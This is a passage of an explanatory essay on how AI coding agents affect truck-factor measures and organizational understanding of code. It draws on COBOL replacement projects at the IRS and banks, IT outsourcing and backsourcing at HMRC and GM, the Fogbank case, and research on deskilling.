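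A team's truck factor can depend on which coding agent it uses. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the work of Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by their accounts, but identifies Claude Code's work by a line naming it as co-author, which users can replace with any text. An algorithm that looks only at the main author would therefore credit Devin's work to Devin and Claude Code's work to a person. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that removes bot accounts from the list of authors, so it may credit nobody with Devin's work. If a team switched from Devin to Claude Code, its truck factor could rise even if nobody had learned more about the system.

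The record of who wrote what is hard to correct afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues took a collection of 7.8 million commits, or saved changes, hid the agents' signatures, and trained programs to recognize the agents' work. When agents' share of the commits was about 6%, as it actually was among recent commits, at most a third of the commits that a program flagged carried an agent's signature. Some of the other flagged commits may also have been agents' work, because the researchers counted a commit as human if they found no sign of AI in it.

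### The 2025 simulation

Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated what happens when developers lose credit for only part of their code. They first compared source files that linked to ChatGPT conversations with the code in those conversations, and found an average copying rate of 39%. Then, in 24 popular projects, they randomly chose between 10% and 50% of each developer's files and deducted 39% of the lines the developer had added to them.

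Because DOA counts changes rather than lines, they used another score, the degree of expertise, or DOE:

DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 × ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36151 × FA − 0.28761 × ln(file size) − 0.19421 × ln(1 + days since last change)

Lines added and days since the last change refer to one developer's work on the file, and file size is in lines.

The simulation covered five scenarios for each of the 24 projects and produced 120 truck factors. Of these, 86 were lower than the original value, one was higher and 33 were unchanged. The median fall was two developers. With half the files affected, the truck factor of the web framework Laravel fell from 212 to 173, while Vue's stayed at 2.

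The effect is small because the formula uses a logarithm. Losing credit for 39% of their added lines lowers a developer's score by about 0.23173 × ln(1 ÷ 0.61) = 0.11, whether they added 100 lines or 10,000. The median score was 2.79. Losing credit for 90% would lower the score by only 0.53, and the developer would keep the bonus for creating the file.

Cury and Avelino assumed that people learn less from code they copy, and did not test what developers understood. Their simulation therefore shows that the truck factor depends on how credit is assigned, but it can't show which developers understand the code. Copying from a chat window is also a milder use of AI than merging whole files from an agent. The choice of score can change the truck factor more than the deduction does. Rails, another web framework, had a truck factor of 9 in the 2016 study and 455 in Cury and Avelino's before any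 deduction, though the later study also covered more years of changes.

### Does authorship still indicate understanding?

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no adjustment can fix these measures. They all depend on the inference that people who wrote a piece of code probably understand it. That inference used to be reasonable because a person generally had to write code before it entered a repository, and writing it usually required at least a temporary theory of it in Naur's sense. Now a person can merge a file without forming any theory of it.

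Suppose Maya merges a new file from the agent and gets the credit. Her score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 = 4.56, whether she studied the file for a day or approved it from her phone. If Tom reads every line but changes nothing, he gets no credit.

Wheeler considers the obvious fixes, such as giving more weight to changes that people reviewed thoroughly, subtracting the agent's lines, or ignoring merges that happened too fast for anyone to have read the code. He rejects them all because any record of authorship is now consistent with people understanding the code fully, partly or not at all. He thinks these records lack the information that a better formula would need.

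This conclusion is too strong. A record can fit every level of understanding and still make some levels more likely than others. Wheeler accepts that programmers always forgot some of their code and pasted in code they did not understand, and that the inference was useful anyway. It is useful as long as people who merge a file understand it better, on average, than people who don't. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues suggests that this is true of people who prompt an agent and check its work, so the inference has weakened but not failed. That experiment tested people soon after they had produced the code, so it provides little evidence about someone who approved a change months ago.

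The truck factor in the 20-file example depends on how many of the agent's files were understood by the engineers who merged them. Crediting those engineers assumes that they understood all of the files, and crediting nobody assumes that they understood none. If each engineer understood two of the four files they merged, 14 of the 20 files would have someone who understood them. Without Maya, only nine would, or 45%, so the truck factor would be 1.

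Wheeler is right where nobody reviews the code, as at StrongDM. There, the name on a merge is almost no evidence that the person understands the code. It may even mislead, because an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a week gets the most credit despite having the least time to read each one.

Reweighting can help where reviewers still read the code. Jabrayilzade and colleagues gave a review half the weight of a commit, added time spent in meetings, and reduced the weight of old contributions. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, their estimates were slightly better than those from the 2016 method. But they studied people reviewing one another's code before coding agents were common. To set weights for agents' code, researchers would have to test directly how much people understand after different kinds of review. Wheeler is therefore right that version history is not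 enough on its own, but it may still be useful alongside such tests.

Wheeler also predicts that in systems with a lot of AI-written code, the truck factor will not predict how well teams handle incidents, while a good measure of understanding will. He says nobody can run this experiment until such a measure exists, but researchers could already test the first half by checking whether teams with higher truck factors still repair unfamiliar faults faster. If they do, as reliably as before, his argument fails by his own standard.

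### How an AI system differs from a key employee

Authorship is even weaker evidence of understanding for an agent than for a person, so counting the agent as one developer can make it look harder to replace than it is. Maya will probably remember something about her refund code next month, while the agent will have only its saved notes, which another provider's agent could also read. The agent may not have understood the code even when it wrote it. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code. A company would learn more by giving several agents the same maintenance tasks and seeing which ones succeed.

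An AI system is also easier to call on than an employee. The company can run 50 copies at any hour, and none of them will fall ill or leave for another job. But if the model is withdrawn, the company loses every copy at once. If five engineers each have a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all five leave that year is 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing all five copies of a model that has a 10% chance of withdrawal is 1 in 10.

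The truck factor can hide this. Suppose six copies of the agent had each written two of the 12 files under separate accounts. The algorithm would have to remove five developers before more than half the files had no author, so the truck factor would be 5. But withdrawing the agent would leave 60% of the files without an author. A company should therefore count AI systems as one developer when considering an event that could remove them all. Two models from the same provider may be separate if the provider retires one, but not if it suspends the company's account.

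An engineer who leaves can usually spend a few weeks handing over the work and may answer questions later. By contrast, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that when an agent's session ends, no colleague is left to ask about the change. But a new engineer may need months to become useful, while another agent can start the same day if it is able to do the work. Teams that rely on replacing agents this quickly need dependable access to some agent, and one interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* called reliable AI infrastructure critical for regenerating code.

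### Testing understanding directly

According to Wheeler, people who understand a system can predict how it will respond to new inputs, find where a change belongs, tell essential behavior from incidental behavior, and work out the reasons for its design. An organization could test these abilities, and could also ask people to repair a fault without the agent. Researchers have validated some tests of this kind, but mostly for measuring one person's understanding of a small amount of code.

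The questions that Balepur and colleagues asked students about their own game are among the better-tested examples. Two students who had not seen the code tried some of the questions and got only 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. The questions also measured something that matters for maintenance, because participants with higher scores did better when they later extended their game without the coding agent, even after the researchers accounted for how well the game worked at the start. But agent users did not do clearly worse on one of the four question types, which asked how the game would behave if part of the code changed, so predicting behavior may be a less sensitive test than it sounds.

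Another way to measure understanding is to ask developers to explain their code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) had ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase and then explain what they had built. Three language models graded each explanation against the code the developer had submitted, because a fluent account of how such a feature usually works may not describe that code. Their grades largely agreed, so the method seems consistent. Explanations and test results matched for eight of the ten developers. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. Nobody has checked whether good explanations predict successful repairs later.

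Having people repair or extend the system without an agent is the test that comes closest to measuring what an organization needs to know. It measures more than understanding, since well-organized code is easier to change, but the organization benefits from that too. No one has validated any test for a whole system and the team that runs it. Wheeler adds that people can prepare for such tests without understanding much, as students do for exams.

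An organization could still make a rough start, because only step 4 of the truck factor depends on authorship. It could replace the list of authors with a list of people who had passed a test on each file, and remove people one by one as before. For the repository with 20 files and three engineers, giving every engineer a half-hour test on every file would take 30 hours. A company with thousands of files would have to choose which ones to test. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) describes a tool that calculates a separate truck factor for each folder and file. A team could do the same with test results, starting with the folders that handle payments or access.

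Small samples give only a rough answer. If engineers working without an agent repaired planted faults in seven of ten randomly chosen components, the share of all components they could repair might be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Engineers would also learn the components they worked on, so the next test would have to use different ones.

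## COBOL mainframes in government and banking

Long before coding agents existed, governments and banks depended on software that few of their employees could safely change. Much of it is written in COBOL ("common business-oriented language"), which dates from 1959 and reads a little like English, as in "SUBTRACT WITHDRAWAL FROM BALANCE". Many of the programs run on mainframes, large computers designed to process enormous numbers of transactions without stopping. People often call these systems impossible to replace, a claim that can be checked against decades of attempts.

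### Old software that still works

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. The file's programs are written in COBOL and in assembly language, which spells out individual steps for the processor. In 2026 the IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns and implemented extensive tax law changes, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). Some refunds were late, partly because the IRS held returns for extra review, but the agency can evidently still adapt its systems to new laws.

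Old programs often run on new machines. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernize. It scored the resulting 69 systems and described the 11 with the worst scores in July 2025, in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*. Four of them show how little the age of the software reveals about the hardware:

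| System | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware | Vendor support for hardware and software | Legacy programming language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, tax processing | 59 years | 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Treasury, tax processing | 51 years | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental Protection Agency, radiation monitoring | 51 years | 16 years | No | No |
| Homeland Security, biometric information | 30 years | 13 years | No | No |

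The tax systems run old code on nearly new computers, while the other two use no legacy languages but run on aging equipment. Together, the 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to run. They come from lists of problem systems, so they are not typical of old government software.

### How much COBOL is there?

Articles about COBOL often cite a huge number of lines still in use. According to *How widely used is COBOL* (2009), the research company Gartner estimated in 1997 that the world had about 300 billion lines of code, 80% of them (240 billion) COBOL. The 80% seems to come from a survey of mainframe users, whose software would be mostly COBOL. The 300 billion may come from a forecast that repairing the world's software for the year 2000 would cost $300 billion, at about a dollar a line.

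In *5,000,000,000 per Year* (2004), the programmer Tim Bray repeated a figure of 220 billion lines of COBOL, with five billion more each year. He had heard it from the head of a company that converted old systems, who credited Gartner. In *220 Billion Lines of COBOL?* (2009), a former magazine editor objected that COBOL vendors had been inflating the number for at least two decades, and remembered when it was 30 billion.

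The largest estimate, 775 to 850 billion lines of COBOL, comes from a survey that the software company Micro Focus commissioned in 2022. *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of ‘Legacy’ Assets* (Woodie, 2022) describes the method. The researchers asked employees how much COBOL their organizations had, weighted the answers by how confident the employees were, and scaled them up using estimates of how many organizations used each kind of computer. They did not disclose how many people answered. Micro Focus sells COBOL tools, so it benefits from a high estimate.

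The counts are also inconsistent. Starting from 220 billion lines in 2004 and adding five billion a year gives 310 billion in 2022 (220 + 18 × 5), less than half the Micro Focus estimate. The true number could be several times smaller or larger than any of these. Even an accurate count would not measure how hard the code is to replace, since an organization can delete a million unneeded lines more easily than it can rewrite a thousand that calculate pensions.

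### Four obstacles to replacement

Old systems are hard to replace because few people know their languages, the reasons for many of their rules are lost, other systems depend on them, and they have to keep running during the replacement. The shortage of skills gets the most attention. GAO found that agencies had trouble hiring people who know COBOL and sometimes paid extra for them. But NPR (2020) reported that 3,000 people applied when New Jersey's governor appealed for COBOL volunteers in April 2020, and that the state soon had enough. A volunteer who knows COBOL still has to learn how New Jersey calculates unemployment benefits. Knowing the programming language wasn't enough for group B in Naur's compiler story either.

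The people who wrote a rule may have left without recording the reason for it. Suppose a bank's COBOL program charges no monthly fee on one type of savings account if the customer opened it before April 1987. A maintainer can see the rule in the code, but can't tell from it whether the bank promised the exemption to customers of a bank it took over, or introduced it for a promotion and forgot to end it.

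Sometimes a program's structure reflects a limit of old computers. The Individual Master File uses two programs to post transactions to accounts and decide on refunds and notices. An IRS document explains that each program could handle only one account, and one tax module within it, at a time. Java, which the IRS chose for the new version, has no such limit. A programmer who didn't know this might copy the two-program split into the new version or search tax law for a reason for it.

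Connections to other software make even correct changes risky. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that virtually all IRS applications depend directly or indirectly on the Individual Master File. In 2013, Treasury's inspector general found that other systems could not yet rely on the database intended to replace the file. According to Tax Notes, that database had needed 2.4 million corrections, and the IRS had been unable to check 431 of its columns for accuracy.

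Because the old system must keep running, an organization has fewer ways to deal with the other three problems. A tax agency cannot suspend refunds for a year while its programmers study the rules, so it has to maintain the old system, build the new one and compare them at the same time. This work takes up the time of the few people who understand the old system.

### Did COBOL fail unemployed people in 2020?

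US unemployment claims reached ten times the previous record early in the pandemic, Wired's *Can’t File for Unemployment?* (2020) reported. State systems slowed or crashed, and many people waited weeks for money. New Jersey's governor blamed systems more than 40 years old, according to Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*.

Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared states that processed claims with COBOL to states with more modern systems. The COBOL states took longer to pay benefits, and their residents' card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more than in otherwise similar states with more modern systems.

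The study is good evidence that old benefit systems did worse, but COBOL may not have been the cause. Hicks argues in *Built to Last* (2020) that New Jersey's COBOL programs kept working while the newer website for filing claims failed. The Nebraska Office of the CIO, in *Legacy Attitudes* (2021), blames states for neglecting maintenance over many years. A COBOL contractor told NPR that people who blame COBOL for a problem are usually wrong.

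Some of these critics have an interest in defending COBOL or their own systems, but their explanation can also account for Navarrete's result. A state that put off replacing its COBOL may also have put off repairing its website and hiring staff. The comparison would then measure the combined effect of these delays, and translating the COBOL into Java would have solved only part of the problem.

### Replacing the Individual Master File

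The IRS began its current attempt to replace the Individual Master File in 2009. By September 2024, it had spent $2 billion and expected to finish in fiscal year 2028. GAO reports that the agency changed its plans several times and that one major milestone slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023.

The best-documented part of the work began in 2016, when the IRS set out to translate the two core programs from assembly language into Java. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, 2024) describes the testing. Engineers ran the same data through the old and new programs and compared the results. They sorted the differences into three groups: errors in the Java, problems in the old system or its data, and differences they could accept after checking the effect on other systems.

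The Java version was also too slow at first. It took 4.6 hours to do work that the IRS needed done in three. The team solved this by running it on four sections of the mainframe instead of two.

Errors were harder to eliminate. The IRS had planned to run the two versions side by side from April to December 2024, but only after the new one had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. In September 2023 the project team reported that it would not meet this condition in time. The IRS's chief information officer then agreed to start the parallel run anyway and fix defects along the way. Under this plan, the new programs would have gone live in January 2025 without having run alongside the old ones at the busiest time of year or been fully tested on the end-of-year work. The IRS would also have had to maintain the old programs in case it needed to return to them.

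The IRS decided to delay a key system until after the 2025 filing season, which could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). In March 2025, the agency paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. In January 2026, Bogage reported in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season* that the agency was abandoning a plan to overhaul much of its mainframe and would connect its existing data systems instead.

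The translation may still have been technically possible. The project met its speed target, and its engineers were repairing the remaining defects. The IRS went through six leaders and lost more than 25,000 employees in the year before the plan changed. A replacement project that takes longer than a government's term has to survive changes in leadership, budget and policy as well as technical problems.

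Other agencies have completed replacements. Of the ten most critical systems GAO identified in *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019), agencies had modernized three by February 2025. One of the other seven was scheduled for completion in 2035. Agencies had completed 28 of the 65 systems on GAO's longer list from the same year. A GovForum summary mentions agencies that succeeded by translating old code into a modern language or moving it to the cloud.

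### TSB and Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Banks have replaced comparable systems, with very different results. TSB, a British bank, had rented its systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, Sabadell's technology company built a new platform, and TSB moved most of its 5.2 million customers to it over one weekend in April 2018. Commonwealth Bank of Australia began replacing its core banking system in 2008 and moved its accounts in stages.

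| | TSB | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About three years from the takeover to the move, then eight months of repairs | About five years |
| Cost | About £330 million in 2018 for the failure's effects, and later a £48.65 million fine | More than A$1 billion, against an original budget of A$580 million |
| Method | Most customers moved at once | Accounts moved in stages |
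| Result | Customers locked out and branches disrupted | Old system replaced |

TSB copied its customers' data successfully, but the new platform could not handle all of them using it. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that neither the platform nor the company running it had been ready. Engineers had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centers. TSB kept the new platform and repaired it while customers struggled to access their money.

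Commonwealth Bank could correct mistakes in one group of accounts before moving the next. It also kept paying, even though running two systems for several years is expensive and the cost rose to almost twice the budget. Moving in stages probably helped, but the IRS also divided its work into stages and did not finish. Staged replacement limits the damage from each mistake if the organization keeps supporting the project long enough.

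Systems described as "impossible to replace" have usually proved slow, costly and dangerous to replace. Some organizations give up, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did with its first three attempts since 2001 to modernize its health records system. Others keep their COBOL code and move it to other computers. Walter Camp, who works for a company that sells this service, told Woodie that such a move takes about a year, while a rewrite takes three or four. His company benefits from that comparison, but a move does let a customer leave a mainframe before anyone has worked out every rule in the code.

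### How AI helps with a replacement

Coding agents could make several of these steps cheaper. Suppose the bank with the 1987 fee rule wants to move its savings accounts to Java. The project might go as follows:

1. A conventional analysis program lists the COBOL files, the data they share and the order in which they run.
2. A language model traces each result, such as the monthly fee, back through the code. It writes the rules in English and notes the lines they come from.
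3. Employees who know the accounts check the rules and decide which to keep.
4. An agent writes the Java version.
5. Engineers run both versions on the same past transactions and compare the balances, letters and files they produce. Agents investigate the differences.

The model in step 2 could find the fee rule in seconds, even if the rule is spread over six files, but it could not find a promise that led to the rule if the code doesn't mention it. The bank might learn of the promise from old contracts or a retired employee, and then record it for whoever maintains the Java version.

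Small differences between languages also matter. Suppose the old program calculates $10.239 in monthly interest and stores it with two decimal places. COBOL drops the extra digit unless the programmer specifies rounding, so the customer gets $10.23. A Java version that rounds would pay $10.24. If the third decimal is equally likely to be any digit, rounding adds a cent to half the accounts. With five million accounts, the bank would pay an extra 5,000,000 × ½ × $0.01 = $25,000 each month.

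Step 5 should catch this error because it affects so many accounts, but it can easily miss a rare one. If a rule applies to one account in a million, a random sample of a million accounts has a 37% chance of containing none:

chance of missing the rule = (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The bank can reduce this risk by testing every account, but those tests can miss rules that apply only at the end of the year or after a customer's death. Agents can help by reading the COBOL and writing test cases for each branch, including branches that no recent transaction has reached.

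### Results from 2025 and 2026

Morgan Stanley's internal tool DevGen.AI turns old code into English specifications, which developers use to write new programs. In 2025 the bank said the tool had processed nine million lines of code in about five months and saved developers an estimated 280,000 hours.

The estimate of 280,000 hours saved depends on how long people would have taken without the tool. It implies that they would have worked through the 9 million lines of code at about 32 lines an hour, which may be reasonable for people who have to understand the code as well as read it. But the estimate comes from the bank, and it does not measure how many of the specifications were right or how many old programs the bank has retired.

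In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, could do much of the analysis needed to replace COBOL systems and shorten these projects from years to quarters. IBM, which makes most mainframes, lost about 13% of its market value that day. The drop shows that investors took the announcement seriously, but they had no completed replacement of a bank or tax system to judge it by.

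Independent research gives more reason for caution, though most of it covers modern languages. In the CodeThread experiment, some rewritten functions passed their tests but still differed from the originals in ways that broke later changes. A COBOL translation could have the same problem. The translator has the original code, which the agents in that experiment lacked. That should help, and the running system can supply many more tests.

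AI also speeds up only some of the work. The IRS had Java versions of its two core programs by 2023 and spent much of the next year finding and fixing differences. A faster translator would have produced those versions sooner, and agents might have fixed the defects faster, but the team would still have needed mainframe time for comparisons, a filing season to test in, and leaders who wanted the project to continue.

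### Understanding restored, or a new dependence?

A bank that uses AI to replace a COBOL system may or may not end up with one its staff understand. Morgan Stanley's method gives staff a chance to learn because they read the specifications and write the new code. A developer who has to explain a fee rule before programming it is likely to notice if nobody knows the reason for it.

If agents instead translate all the COBOL directly into Java and engineers check only that the outputs match, the comprehension debt stays about the same, as it does with regenerated software. The bank can hire Java programmers more easily, which reduces one of the four obstacles, but it may now need agents for every change. The new code may also retain structures that made sense only on a 1960s computer.

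The bank could also keep its COBOL and use agents to explain and repair it. This avoids a dangerous migration and reduces the need for retired programmers. The Financial Times, quoted on Slashdot, notes that COBOL systems work but that when one stops, it is hard to find out why. An agent that can trace the fault would be valuable then. If the bank then stops training people in COBOL, it will depend on agents instead of a few experts.

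Such a dependence could still be an improvement. A bank with two COBOL programmers in their seventies may have no realistic plan for when they retire, whereas several companies sell agents that can read COBOL. The two programmers are also best able to check what the agents find. If the bank starts using agents while the programmers are still there, they can correct rules the agents get wrong and explain the fee exemption to younger colleagues.

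## Losing in-house capability through outsourcing

A bank that relies on AI agents after its COBOL programmers retire is outsourcing their work. Organizations have outsourced IT for decades, usually to companies that employ people to do it. Some organizations later found that they could no longer do the work themselves, and a few have tried to bring it back in-house.

### How the ability disappears

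Suppose the wholesaler pays a contractor to maintain its stock system. Four of the wholesaler's six programmers move to the contractor, and two stay to manage the contract. Little changes in the first year, because the two who stayed can still read the code and phone their old colleagues. By the fifth year, one of the two has left, and the other has spent her time on budgets and meetings while the contractor rebuilt half the system.

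The wholesaler then asks the contractor to add a second warehouse, and the contractor quotes 60 days of work. The remaining manager cannot tell whether 20 days would be enough, whether the proposed design is sound, or what she has forgotten to ask for. She could not take the system back either, because nobody on the staff could run it.

The wholesaler lost the ability to do the work almost as soon as the four programmers left. It could still supervise the work for a few more years, because the two managers had once done the job and could specify what was needed and judge the price and the result. A company can reasonably hire a contractor to do the work, but it cannot safely rely on that contractor to supervise the work as well.

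### The UK tax authority's Aspire contract

The Inland Revenue, which collected income tax in the UK, outsourced its IT to the American company EDS from 1994 to 2004, according to Computing's *HMRC extends Accenture and Capgemini deals, as Aspire breakup lumbers on*. It then gave the work to the consulting company Capgemini under a contract called Aspire. The Inland Revenue became part of HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) in 2005, and Aspire grew to cover 84% of HMRC's technology spending.

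HMRC's outsourced systems worked well. In 2013–14 the average HMRC employee lost 387 working minutes to unavailable technology, down from 2,736 six years earlier. But the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, concluded in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) that HMRC had been "overly dependent" on its suppliers' technical capability from 2004 to 2012, which limited its ability to manage the contract. HMRC and Capgemini changed the scope, schedule or budget of more than 80% of projects after agreeing them, which made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account.

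HMRC also traded some of its bargaining power for savings. In 2007 it gave up the right to withdraw services from the contract. In 2009 it granted the suppliers exclusivity and suspended for two years its option to compare their prices with the market.

The auditors estimated that HMRC would spend £10.4 billion by 2017, compared with the £4.1 billion figure it had used to evaluate Capgemini's bid. Most of the difference paid for extra work and a three-year extension, so it does not measure the cost of dependence. HMRC probably overpaid, since its own price comparisons showed rates above the market, but it never put any significant part of the contract out to competition to find out by how much.

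### Taking the work back

As a first step, HMRC reached an outline agreement in January 2012 to manage Capgemini's two main subcontractors directly, partly to understand their services better before inviting other companies to bid. Completing that step took three years. HMRC then planned to end all Aspire services by June 2017 and bring in up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff.

The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) describes how HMRC scaled back that plan. In early 2015, Capgemini learned that other public bodies were extending their IT contracts, and refused to hand over services early unless HMRC extended some of its own contracts. HMRC had also promised the government savings and extra tax revenue that depended on its systems running without interruption. It therefore left several services with the existing suppliers until 2020. HMRC estimated that this cut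 the net benefit of replacing Aspire from £565 million to between £233 million and £374 million, but thought the lower risk was worth the loss.

Capgemini's staff had most of the knowledge HMRC needed, including hard-to-find skills in old systems. HMRC set up a government-owned company to employ them, so that it could offer suitable pay without setting a precedent for the rest of the civil service. The first 228 people moved in December 2015. By April 2016, HMRC had assessed about two-thirds of its IT staff and found that, on average, they still needed to become competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required.

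HMRC budgeted up to £700 million to replace Aspire and expected to save about £200 million a year. In *The Columbus Programme*, published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, HMRC reports that Aspire ended on schedule on 30 June 2017, that about 750 people had transferred in the first three waves, and that the program cost less than planned. Changing contractors in 2004 had cost much less, with HMRC spending £75 million on procurement and transition without interrupting services, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue Customs Aspire the re-competition of outsourced IT services*. The two programs covered different work, so comparing their costs gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to bring work back in-house than to change contractors.

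By March 2022, HMRC still had not regained the ability to maintain some of its oldest software. That month, without inviting other bids, it gave Capgemini a £214.5 million contract to support a group of old tax and benefit applications. HMRC explained in the contract notice, *Core Business Platform Support and Maintenance Services* (2022), that only Capgemini had the necessary knowledge because it had supported the applications for 18 years. HMRC planned to retire some of them and modernize the others so that other companies could bid to support them.

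In July 2025 HMRC added another £107.3 million, stating in *Retained Core Business Services (CBP)* (2025) that changing supplier was "not feasible for technical reasons". The increase was exactly half the original price, the most that procurement law allowed on those grounds. To avoid a competition, HMRC had to claim that no other supplier could do the work, so its statements are not neutral evidence. But they are consistent with its history. By 2017 HMRC had regained much of its ability to supervise its IT, including control of how its systems fit together, but Capgemini still had the detailed knowledge needed to do some of the work.

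### General Motors and its contractor's staff

General Motors began outsourcing after it bought EDS in 1984. It spun EDS off in 1996 but kept using its services, including after Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2008. By 2012 outside companies provided about 90% of GM's IT services. Gardner Web's *GM aims to absorb most of its IT work* reports that only about 1,500 of the 10,000 people running GM's IT were its own employees.

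InformationWeek's *General Motors Will Slash Outsourcing In IT Overhaul* reported that GM's new chief information officer, Randy Mott, planned to reverse the proportions of outsourced and in-house IT work in about three years. Gardner Web puts the period at five years. Datamation's *3000 HP IT staffers will go to work for GM* reported that GM also planned to hire 3,000 Hewlett-Packard employees who already ran and developed GM's systems. These accounts date from the start of the program, so they describe how GM planned to recover the knowledge, but not what the program cost or how well it worked.

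Researchers call bringing outsourced work back in-house "backsourcing". Bhagwatwar, Hackney and Desouza (2011) examined it at JPMorgan Chase and the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, and treated it as a problem of bringing knowledge back into the company. HMRC and GM both brought knowledge back by hiring people who already knew the systems. HMRC also moved services in stages and recruited senior technical staff who could judge the suppliers' work. These steps seem sensible, but a few cases cannot show which matter most, and organizations are more likely to publicize a return that went well.

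### Fogbank, a process that its makers forgot

An organization can lose a skill without giving the work to anyone else. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarines, and then stopped production. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production plant and kept only a small pilot plant.

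The NNSA recognized the danger in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes the NNSA's plan to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material. But the new plant opened about a year late. The NNSA interrupted work at the pilot plant to pay for other programs, and dropped the alternative material partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

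In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing the alternative material, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

Better records might not have been enough. According to *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the new plant's cleaning process removed. The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

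The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supports nuclear arms reduction, argues that GAO's findings are evidence of bad management rather than lost expertise. In a reply the Center published, the NNSA acknowledged that retirements had made the job harder, though it said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Both explanations are probably right. The NNSA had lost the knowledge and had to relearn the process, and its management mistakes left it too little time.

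### Does using AI have the same effect?

The best-known evidence that skilled people get worse after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out suspicious areas on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

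| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. This may be because the doctors had come to wait for the AI's prompts and searched less actively themselves.

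But the study was observational, and other things changed when the AI arrived. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they had without it three months earlier. If the AI helped, as the last two rows suggest, something else probably lowered the rate in both groups. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or reliance on AI may have made the doctors less attentive in every examination. The study had no comparison group of centers that went without AI throughout, so it cannot separate these explanations.

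A convincing replication would introduce AI at different times in comparable centers and keep measuring unaided performance in all of them. It would also need to last longer than three months, to show whether the doctors adapt or keep getting worse, and whether a few weeks of unaided practice restores their skill.

The result applies only loosely to software. A doctor using this AI still performs the whole examination, while a developer using a coding agent may not write any code and so gets less practice. Software maintenance also requires knowledge of a particular system, which people can lose even if their general programming skill stays the same.

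### Where future experts come from

Organizations also lose experts when they stop training beginners, though the effect takes years to appear. A simple formula describes the number of experts:

experts next year = experts now − experts who leave + beginners who finish training

Suppose a company has 20 expert engineers, of whom 10% leave each year, and hires two beginners a year, who take five years to become experts. The number of experts stays at 20. If agents take over the beginners' work and the company stops hiring them, it will still have 20 experts after five years, because the beginners it has already hired will still become experts. After ten years it will have about 12. If it starts hiring again then, the first new experts will be ready five years later, when only about seven of the earlier experts remain.

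In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which may explain part of the fall. But the researchers found similar declines among young workers in other jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

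These figures measure jobs rather than learning. A company with half as many beginners could still produce enough experts if AI helped each one learn faster, or if fewer left. But Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar Python library suggests that AI may leave beginners knowing less. Companies also have less reason to pay for training if they expect agents to do the work, or hope to hire experts trained elsewhere.

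### Where the comparison with outsourcing fails

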